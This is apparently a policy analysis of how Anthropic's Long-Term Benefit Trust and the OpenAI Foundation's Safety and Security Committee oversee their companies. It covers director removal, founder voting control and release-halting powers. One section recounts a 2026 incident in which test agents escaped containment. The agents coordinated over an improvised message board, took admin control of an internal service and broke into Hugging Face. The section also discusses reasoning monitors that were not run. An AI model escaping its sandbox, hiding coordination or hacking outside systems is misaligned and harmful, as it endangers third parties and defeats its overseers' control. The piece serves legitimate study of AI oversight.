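The trustees may owe a further duty to the company and its other stockholders. Since 2025, Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest have counted anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors at their discretion as a controlling stockholder. The trust nearly fits that description. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), a controlling stockholder, Edward Lampert, had removed two directors because they planned to liquidate part of the business. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes this way must not harm the company or its other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. It upheld the removals because Lampert had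 sincerely believed that the liquidation would destroy value.

Trustees who removed two directors to stop a launch would be in a more awkward position, since they would know the delay would cost stockholders money. A court would probably consider Anthropic's public benefit, but no court has yet had to decide the question. Under the same 2025 amendments, controlling stockholders don't have to pay damages for carelessness alone.

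### Electing and removing directors

The trust's Class T stock is a single share. Head Topics reports that the five trustees vote it as a unit and cannot sell it. Unless the trust agreement requires more, three of the five can normally decide how to vote. Under Delaware's default rules, a class of stock that elects a director can also remove that director without giving a reason, and stockholders can act by signing a written consent without a meeting. If Anthropic's charter does not change those rules, three trustees could remove a director quickly.

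Replacing him takes much longer. The trustees have to find a suitable person willing to serve, and the new director must then learn enough to cast an informed vote. If the trustees first heard of the dispute three weeks before the launch, the model would probably ship before a new director was ready to vote. The power to replace directors is therefore poorly suited to stopping one release. It works better against a board that has repeatedly ignored its safety team, or when directors vote knowing that they could be replaced.

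Trustees can't tell the directors they elect how to vote. A director owes the balancing duty to the company and its stockholders, and would breach it by simply following the trustees' instructions. TheWrap expected these directors to still remember who nominated them and why, which seems right. In practice, the trustees' influence depends on choosing people who already take safety seriously and will say so to a chief executive who wants to move quickly.

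The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023. At that time, the trust elected only one of the five directors. It now elects a majority, and those directors could dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

That same week, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. OpenAI's directors had no duty to earn profits for stockholders, whereas Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' financial interests. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening at Anthropic too.

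Hadfield's argument seems stronger. The balancing duty requires directors to consider what dismissing the chief executive would cost stockholders, but it doesn't prevent the dismissal. Directors who wanted to go ahead would find it harder to get four votes than to meet that duty.

### Counting to four votes

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic's seven directors are chosen. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of them through its share. Head Topics reports that the trust elects three, other stockholders elect three, and the seventh needs the nominating committee's consent.

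These accounts are compatible. In its registration statement, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. The word "generally" allows for the committee's consent, and "authorized" means that the majority is counted by seats, including vacant ones. So the trust has four seats but fully controls only three of them.

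Suppose the board votes on the eight-week delay, and the trust's three freely chosen directors want it but the three directors whom other stockholders elected do not. Real directors wouldn't divide so neatly, and Anthropic's chief executive might well favor a delay himself, but in a split like this the seventh director would decide the vote.

| Seventh seat | For the delay | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
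| Director who agrees with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The board delays |
| Director who agrees with management | 3 | 4 | The board launches |
| Vacant | 3 | 3 | A tie |

If the seventh director changes her mind about safety after her election, the trustees can't remove her unless the committee agrees. The founders also can't remove her without the trustees, so she may be the most independent person on the board.

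The committee can deny the trust its majority without seating an ally, by refusing every candidate and leaving the seat empty. A tied board vote would then stop a model's release if management needs the board's approval, but not if management can go ahead unless the board objects.

Before Anthropic listed its shares, its charter let the chief executive break tied board votes, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an October 7, 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). At the time, the trustees had filled three of their four board seats, choosing Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Other stockholders had chosen chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented holders of preferred stock. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei had the deciding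 vote, apparently even on his own dismissal, though ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would have made that vote easy to challenge. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so the rule may have been dropped then.

The founders' influence over the nominating committee comes from the trust's own power. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of the board. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, explains that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Amodei, a founder, therefore helps decide whom the trust may seat.

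### The founders' 50.1 percent

The founders have more direct influence over the other three seats. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still with the company gets one vote on how to use the single Class F share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* adds that a majority decides. Four of the seven founders can therefore cast 50.1 percent of the general vote and fill all three seats, even if every other stockholder objects. Dario and Daniela Amodei need two of the other five founders to vote with them.

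Anthropic defends this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders' vote protects the mission against outside investors. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases couldn't win a board seat, however many shares it bought. The vote would also help the trustees in a dispute with investors if the founders agreed with them, but it helps the founders when the trustees' dispute is with them.

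Anthropic's founders and trustees have very different amounts of money at stake. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including options. At the $83 offering price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 1 percent, each founder would lose about $200 million, and a trustee would lose nothing. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $40 million. A loss of that size is still a good reason to have someone else check their judgment about a delay.

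According to the prospectus, the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other stockholders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that neither the founders' nor the trust's voting rights depend on how much of the company they own. The founders could therefore keep the same vote after giving away most of their shares, which would weaken their financial motive to launch early.

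The Class F share is temporary. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Standard reports that at about that point, directors will begin serving staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Companies have often used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs at least two annual elections to win a majority.

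It could also slow down the trustees. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders of a company with a staggered board can remove directors only for cause, roughly meaning serious misconduct. Voting for a launch the trustees disliked would not qualify. The charter can set a different rule for Class T directors, and the prospectus describes a power to remove them. Trustees should check that this power survives the change, because otherwise they could gain control of the company but lose the quickest way to exercise it.

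### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. In announcing Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is useful for assessing whether the evidence justifies a release, although AI developers have not had the decades that drug companies have had to agree on what counts as adequate evidence.

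Under Delaware law, a board committee has whatever powers the board delegates to it. The board could let this committee halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, or limit it to recommendations. The committee has two members, so both normally need to agree before it can act. The full board can usually take back any power it delegated.

The committee probably helps the trustees most by giving them people to talk to. Two directors the trustees chose can question the safety team regularly, and a trustee who wants to know whether the board took a test result seriously can ask them first. But both men have demanding careers outside AI, so, like the trustees, they depend heavily on what staff and outside experts tell them.

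### Information, lawyers and money

A trustee has several ways to learn about a safety problem, and most of them depend on someone else's judgment about what she needs to know. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023 that Class T stock entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A merger would count, but a new model probably would not, since releasing models is the company's ordinary business. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors before the company acts, but it does not let them veto the action.

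Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when more capable models needed stronger safeguards, dealt more directly with the decisions that matter most for safety. In some cases where management judged that a model didn't need the stronger safeguards, it had to share the supporting report with the board and the trustees before going ahead. But a company policy is much easier to change than a charter, so trustees who rely on a policy for information should at least ask to hear about proposed changes before the board votes on them.

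If the company refuses a request for information, the trustees can ask the directors they elected, who have much broader access. They can also inspect core records, including board minutes and papers, as Delaware law allows any stockholder with a proper purpose to do. It is harder to say whether they can demand legal advice that the company regards as privileged. Their strongest leverage is informal. Directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to get the trustees an answer.

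A trustee's right to information is of limited use if she can't evaluate what she receives. Suppose Anthropic sends her 400 pages of test logs and its lawyer's opinion that a launch is lawful. She would want her own technical expert and lawyer to read them. Anthropic's lawyer works for the company and may have to take its side in a dispute with the trustees.

General trust law lets trustees hire advisers when they reasonably need them and pay them from the trust's property. That is enough for most trusts, but this trust's main asset is a share that pays no dividends and that the trustees can't sell. Unless someone else has given the trust money, any money for trustees' fees, lawyers, experts, staff or defending a lawsuit has to come from Anthropic.

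A trustee considering the job should find out who sets her fee and the budget for advisers, and whether anyone at Anthropic can reduce either after she has been difficult. The trust agreement should set out these details, but Anthropic had not made it public when loops described the structure in October 2026. Anthropic has said that trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a person can take a salary from a company without owning any of it. Paying for one law firm and two part-time technical experts would be trivial for a company that held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, a figure The Tech Portal takes from the amended prospectus. The company should commit the money in advance, so that the trustees don't have to ask management to pay for a review of its own decision.

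### Who can enforce the trust

The 2023 terms allow Anthropic, and long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings, to enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic would act through its board, so directors the trustees had chosen would have to agree to sue them. That seems unlikely unless something has gone badly wrong.

Qualifying stockholders have more reason to sue. If only the size and length of a holding count, Amazon and Google could qualify. An investor who bought shares at the listing would have to wait to meet the holding period, and would need many other stockholders to join the suit to reach the required percentage.

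The people who can sue are thus likely to care mainly about one half of the trust's purpose. They might sue trustees who filled the board with directors opposed to every launch. Amazon seems much less likely to sue trustees for letting Anthropic release too much too soon. Trustees who re-elect everybody each year are therefore fairly safe, and active ones run more legal risk.

The risk is modest even for them. Delaware law allows a trust agreement to excuse trustees from liability for anything short of willful misconduct, and anyone agreeing to serve would be wise to insist on such a clause. But a lawsuit could take up a year of a part-time trustee's attention.

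### Overriding the trustees

Morley and colleagues described two ways to change the trust's terms. Normally, the trustees and either the board or the stockholders have to agree. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change them without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained the right to elect more directors.

The designers did this because nobody had tried such an arrangement before. They were giving five people who choose their own successors the power to elect most of a major company's board, with no owner or voter above them. Someone needed a way to stop those five if they became incompetent or fell under the influence of a rival or a government. Anthropic expected to learn from experience, so it made changes easier in the early years, when mistakes in the design were more likely and the trust had less power.

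In a 2024 essay titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the conditions for doing so. If a few large investors could gather the necessary votes, the trust could act only when they didn't object. He allowed that the voting threshold might be high enough to make this unrealistic, but complained that outsiders had no way to check.

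On some points the later documents favor Anthropic. In the October charter, loops found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. From this, loops inferred that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. Amazon and Google, the investors a critic would most naturally worry about, hold stock without a general vote.

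But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the power to override it still exists after the listing, though different people hold it. Stein-Perlman would then have been right about the power, although he was worried about investors. Anthropic created a separate class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders. It has no economic rights and carries votes only on certain limited matters.

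If the 2023 rule still applied in its original form, the founders and a few friendly funds might also now be able to meet a threshold that once required broad agreement among investors, because the founders hold so much of the vote. By a rough calculation, they have about 59 percent of the general vote. Anthropic's outstanding stock was worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 13.3 billion shares, or about 9.5 billion without the 28 percent that Amazon and Google own. The founders hold about 1.7 billion of those 9.5 billion shares, or 18 percent, which gives them about 9 of the Class A stock's 49.9 percentage points of the vote. Class F gives them another 50.1. To reach two-thirds, the founders would need about a fifth of the votes that other people hold, and to reach 85 percent they would need nearly two-thirds of them.

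Giving employees a say is a sensible check in some ways. They know more about the models than any investor, and some of them joined because they worried about AI. If the founders wanted to override the trust to rush out a dangerous model, the safety team could campaign against it. But most employees also own stock or options. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, Time reports, staff who held valuable equity joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing for his return, and he was back within five days. OpenAI's staff did this without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees may have one, so a similar revolt against the trust could succeed under the company's own rules.

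The registration statement also covers what happens if the trust's Class T stock disappears or passes to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. In either case, The Standard reports, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. They would still have the balancing duty, but only the company's ordinary voters would choose them. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is reasonable for a company that hopes to outlive its founders, but the explanation leaves open who will judge whether circumstances have changed enough.

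Since the listing, neither the trustees nor the founders can make a major move in secret. A listed American company generally has four business days to report that a director has left or that control of the company has changed. Trustees who removed a director over a launch would have to defend the decision publicly within a week, probably while the share price was falling. Founders who overrode the trust would have to explain why they had disabled a safeguard that Anthropic describes on the first page of its prospectus.

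## Overseeing OpenAI from its nonprofit board

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers over OpenAI than the Long-Term Benefit Trust has over Anthropic. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release without replacing any directors. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the people who hold these powers would have to use them against a board they belong to.

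### Control of the board and the charter

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's powers. OpenAI signed it so that the Attorney General would not oppose the restructuring. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. As long as the Foundation keeps the stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove directors, but "sole" doesn't cover removal, so the memorandum leaves room for other stockholders to remove them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacement. The same paragraph lets the Foundation's board give up the stock.

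Paragraph 7 gives the Foundation a veto over changes that would weaken its control. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or the governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, or to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to amend the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder. With some exceptions for Class B stock, it needs approval to create any new shares that vote on directors, so managers can't on their own sell investors a rival class of voting stock before a listing.

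Under paragraphs 5 and 6, the Foundation's directors must use their powers to further the mission, and they owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public. An Anthropic trustee could support directors who rejected the eight-week delay because of its cost to stockholders, but a Foundation director would need a reason connected to the mission.

### Halting a release

Replacing directors to stop a launch would be as slow at OpenAI as at Anthropic, so the restructuring agreements let the SSC keep a faster way to do it. A nonprofit's committee can't normally give orders to another company, even one the nonprofit controls, so the SSC gets its authority from both the Foundation and the PBC. The Foundation's board assigned it to oversee safety and security in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. Paragraph 9 then requires a contract in which the PBC gives the committee "an effective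 approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Delaware has expressly allowed companies to give their stockholders approval rights by contract since 2024, after a Court of Chancery ruling cast doubt on the practice.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model meets the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. For example, if the framework permitted a release unless testers got usable help in more than 20 of 200 attempts, a model that helped in 11 would pass, and managers who launched it would be following OpenAI's policy. The SSC could still delay the release by, say, eight weeks.

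That discretion matters most when the framework sets no standard. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classed Astra, a model it was about to release, as having critical cyber capabilities. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out that the framework specified no safeguards for a model at that level. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025 and had planned to add those safeguards before any model reached that level. Unless OpenAI gave the SSC some other written standard, the committee's members had to rely on their own judgment about Astra.

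Anyone using these powers must disregard profit. Paragraph 8 applies the mission-only rule to the SSC's members as well as to the PBC's directors. It cites Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, under which the board manages the company except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Section 141(a) is probably OpenAI's best answer to a stockholder who argues that a PBC can't leave stockholders' financial interests out of the interests it balances. The stockholder would reply that the PBC provisions are more specific than Section 141(a).

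Both the rule and the approval right depend on whether a decision concerns "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon clearly counts, but signing a Pentagon contract or halving the safety team's budget might not. The contract between the PBC and the Foundation may settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

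### What the committee's chair receives

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the Foundation but not of the PBC. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He also receives everything the PBC regularly sends its directors, plus any additional information they get about AI safety and security.

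Unlike Anthropic's trustees, Kolter doesn't have to ask for the safety advice that goes to the directors. If their papers include a memo from the safety team, he gets it too. He can also hear the chief executive argue for a launch before deciding whether his committee should step in. The paragraph granting this access makes no exception for legal advice, although privilege may complicate that.

If staff never send the memo to the directors, Kolter might still be able to get it under paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research and employees. Like the trustees, though, he would have to know what to ask for.

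### Two formal delays

Kolter testified about how the committee works in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, he said, it had delayed a model by asking for more information or data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

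Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC affects what OpenAI does. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). The testimony is at least a partial answer to his criticism. The informal delays may be the stronger evidence, since they suggest that OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review before releasing a model.

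But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The committee existed before the restructuring, so both formal delays could have come before the agreements took effect. A three-day wait for a missing test result would also be very different from an eight-week delay that cost $1.2 billion. The lack of pushback is just as ambiguous, because managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked for anything they much objected to.

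### The Hugging Face incident

Kolter was discussing models that had reached final review, but the hardest test of OpenAI's oversight so far came from models far from release.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, and it relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26, give the dates.

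| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | One internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not learn the significance of this |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal service | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
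| July 5–6 | After the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and told the vendor |
| July 7 | The leaders in charge still didn't understand what the agents had been doing together | The company resumed hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the agents breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
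| July 19–21 | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and on July 20 they made the connection to Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public announcement |

The first warning came more than six weeks before the break-in. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. One team had seen the message board, but the people with authority over the July 5 incident had not heard about it or had not understood what it meant. This failure of escalation could happen even at a company whose engineers were all careful.

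The company had also built software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the tests involved. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because its researchers had improved the software using what they learned from the incident.

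The two sides of a later lawsuit disagree about who discovered the problem. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own alert came first and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. But Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack on July 16, three days before that alert.

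### The committee's part in the incident

Very little is public about what the SSC did. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Its August account covers decisions by the security team, the responders and their leaders, but does not mention the committee. In September, Not For Private Gain still did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

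Quite possibly nobody had told Kolter what the message board meant. If the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know, the PBC's directors probably didn't either, and Kolter has a right only to what those directors receive. The committee may have heard about the crash and the intrusion, which would have sounded like an ordinary security problem.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the incident. That seems like the wrong criticism, because the rule binds the PBC's directors and the SSC's members, and an on-call responder advised letting the June 27 test continue. Showing a breach would require a decision that the directors made with money in mind. The better criticism is that the directors, as far as anyone can tell, made no decision.

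A committee of part-time directors shouldn't be deciding in the middle of the night whether to stop a test, but it can set rules beforehand. Paragraph 9 covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so the SSC could probably have required OpenAI to run its monitors on every test run with the safeguards off, report any escape to the committee within a day, and get the committee's consent before a restart. The consent rule might have made the biggest difference, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it found that an intruder had taken over an internal system.

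OpenAI has since written some rules of this kind itself. Responders are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The August account doesn't specify whether a restart needs the SSC's approval.

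It should be, at least after a serious escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, applies at external deployment, but the Hugging Face agents escaped during research. A model can now do a great deal of damage before anyone proposes releasing it.

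Another problem with the SSC overseeing the review is that its members would be judging their own work, because a thorough review would have to cover why the committee had not required any of these rules before July. This problem is greatest for Kolter, who has chaired the committee since before the restructuring.

### Nine directors on two boards

In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the PBC. Paul Christiano then became the eleventh director and the second, after Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Sam Altman sits on both.

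If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove a PBC director who kept voting for hasty launches, they would need six votes, assuming the Foundation's board decides by simple majority. At least four of the nine shared directors would have to vote against a colleague, who may well be at the meeting. Six votes could also reduce the SSC's authority. Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before making that change, but does not require his consent.

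Delaware law doesn't let a director who serves two companies favor one over the other. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two of UOP's directors were also directors and officers of its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to work out how much Signal could afford to pay for the rest of UOP's shares, and didn't tell UOP's other directors the result. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the two directors owed undivided loyalty to both companies.

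The mission-only rule removes most of this legal conflict on safety questions, because a shared director has to serve the mission in both roles. The conflict remains on almost everything else. For example, the same nine people may have to decide how many of the PBC's engineers the Foundation should get for free, where the interests of the Foundation and the PBC's investors conflict.

The rule also can't remove a director's personal reasons for wanting OpenAI to grow. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Altman has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion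 fund for AI data centers.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software could easily wait eight weeks for a new model, but a partner in a data-center fund has more to lose if the whole industry slows down. Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's own board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets the requirement if independence only means not being an employee.

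Critics outside AI safety have made the same complaint. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asking whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards. The training covers their duties to each board and is meant to keep divided loyalties from leading them to serve private interests instead of the mission. The PBC's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers who know corporate and nonprofit law.

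The compliance officer is an odd choice of teacher, because he or she works for the business that the Foundation oversees and would have to explain, among other things, when the directors should use their powers against its management. An outside lawyer could do this more comfortably, but the paragraph doesn't specify who chooses or pays the lawyer. If the PBC's legal department does, the lawyer has an incentive to keep the department's business. The memorandum suggests that the two organizations share legal staff closely, since a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed it on behalf of the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. A lawyer whom Kolter and Christiano had picked would be a better teacher, and could also advise them when they disagreed with everyone else.

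### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself in his government job from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It also made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The memorandum guarantees observer access only to the SSC's chair, so OpenAI could apparently withdraw Christiano's without breaking its agreement.

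His appointment satisfied paragraph 14, which gave OpenAI until late October to find a second nonprofit-only director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment posted around the anniversary of the restructuring, called it the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The first criticism is fair, because OpenAI appointed only the one additional director the paragraph required. The second is a bit harsh, since the appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline.

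The choice of Christiano matters more than the date. He can read a test log himself, which most of Anthropic's current trustees can't, and he seems unlikely to give OpenAI false comfort. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC is hard to judge by that standard, because its most detailed public account of its own work came from a witness in a lawsuit.

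Christiano's vote counts for more on the committee than on the full board. When OpenAI gave the SSC its present form in 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. If none of them has left, Christiano is the fifth member. He and Kolter would need only one of the committee's three shared directors to halt a release, but four of the board's nine shared directors to remove a PBC director. D'Angelo might vote with them even though his company does business with OpenAI, since he was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

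### Staff for a part-time committee

The SSC's members all have other work. For a single release, they might have to read hundreds of pages of test results, question the testers, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Such committees usually rely on staff, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the PBC.

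Until recently, the Foundation had hardly any staff. It made its first full-time hires in March, when Taylor explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* how it was starting to use its new resources. The hires it announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and six months later it still had no chief executive.

At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten what they promised the attorneys general. Taylor may only have meant that the Foundation runs no laboratory. But he chairs the board that the SSC belongs to, so it is strange that he described the nonprofit's work without mentioning oversight.

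The restructuring agreements give the Foundation a way to fix this. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to lend it, free of charge, whatever employees, research and models it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. *Not For Private Gain* rates this provision "potentially noncompliant" as well, but the PBC would break it only by refusing something the Foundation needed. If the Foundation never asked, its own directors are at fault. The *Report Card* goes further and says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. Paragraph 13 doesn't mention the SSC, though a Foundation director who left the committee without help might be failing in her duty of care.

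Borrowed staff are only a partial solution, because an engineer on loan to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will eventually return to a job under the managers she has been checking. The OpenAI Foundation can afford to hire its own people. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the $1 billion it planned in March to spend over the following year.

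Employees can also inform the SSC directly, if they aren't afraid to. In October 2026, three safety researchers wrote to it a week after OpenAI had fired them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed the SSC and two advisory bodies as the people with "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent research group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues and left them unsure what they could say and to whom.

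The letter gives only one side of the story and may leave out good reasons OpenAI had for the dismissals. But the SSC can look into their effect without first deciding who was right. In May a warning failed to reach the people who could act on it, apparently without anyone trying to hide it, and such failures would be much more likely if staff were afraid. Since paragraph 13 gives the Foundation access to the PBC's employees, the committee could interview the remaining safety staff privately, without their managers.

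### The critics' scorecards

Not For Private Gain's September update goes through 20 of OpenAI's commitments one by one. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain coalition called the deal's final terms a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

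| Finding in September 2026 | Number of commitments | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power to appoint directors; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's approval right; its chair's access; training for shared directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; independent PBC directors |
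| Partly compliant, uncertain or not yet due | 4 | Protection of teenagers; the PBC's board committees; the second nonprofit-only director; the annual mission report |

Even these critics did not find a clear breach, but that offers limited reassurance because "presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI can check. The attorneys general probably know more, since they meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

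The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and less careful. It has no byline. Its writers mention a letter they sent to Bonta in May 2026 about the board's lack of independence, and they cite Not For Private Gain as an outside watchdog, so they are probably a different group. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control of the PBC but not the intent. They also reported that about two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares.

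On safety, they wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But the closures they describe took place over about two years, and OpenAI disbanded the first of the four, its Superalignment team, in 2024. The earlier closures may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but they can't be breaches of an agreement made in October 2025. The writers' argument is stronger for the Preparedness team, which they say OpenAI closed just before the Hugging Face incident.

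Another watchdog, the Midas Project, complained more narrowly that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed a watchdog's earlier accusation, in February, that another of its models broke the same California law.

### California's lawsuit

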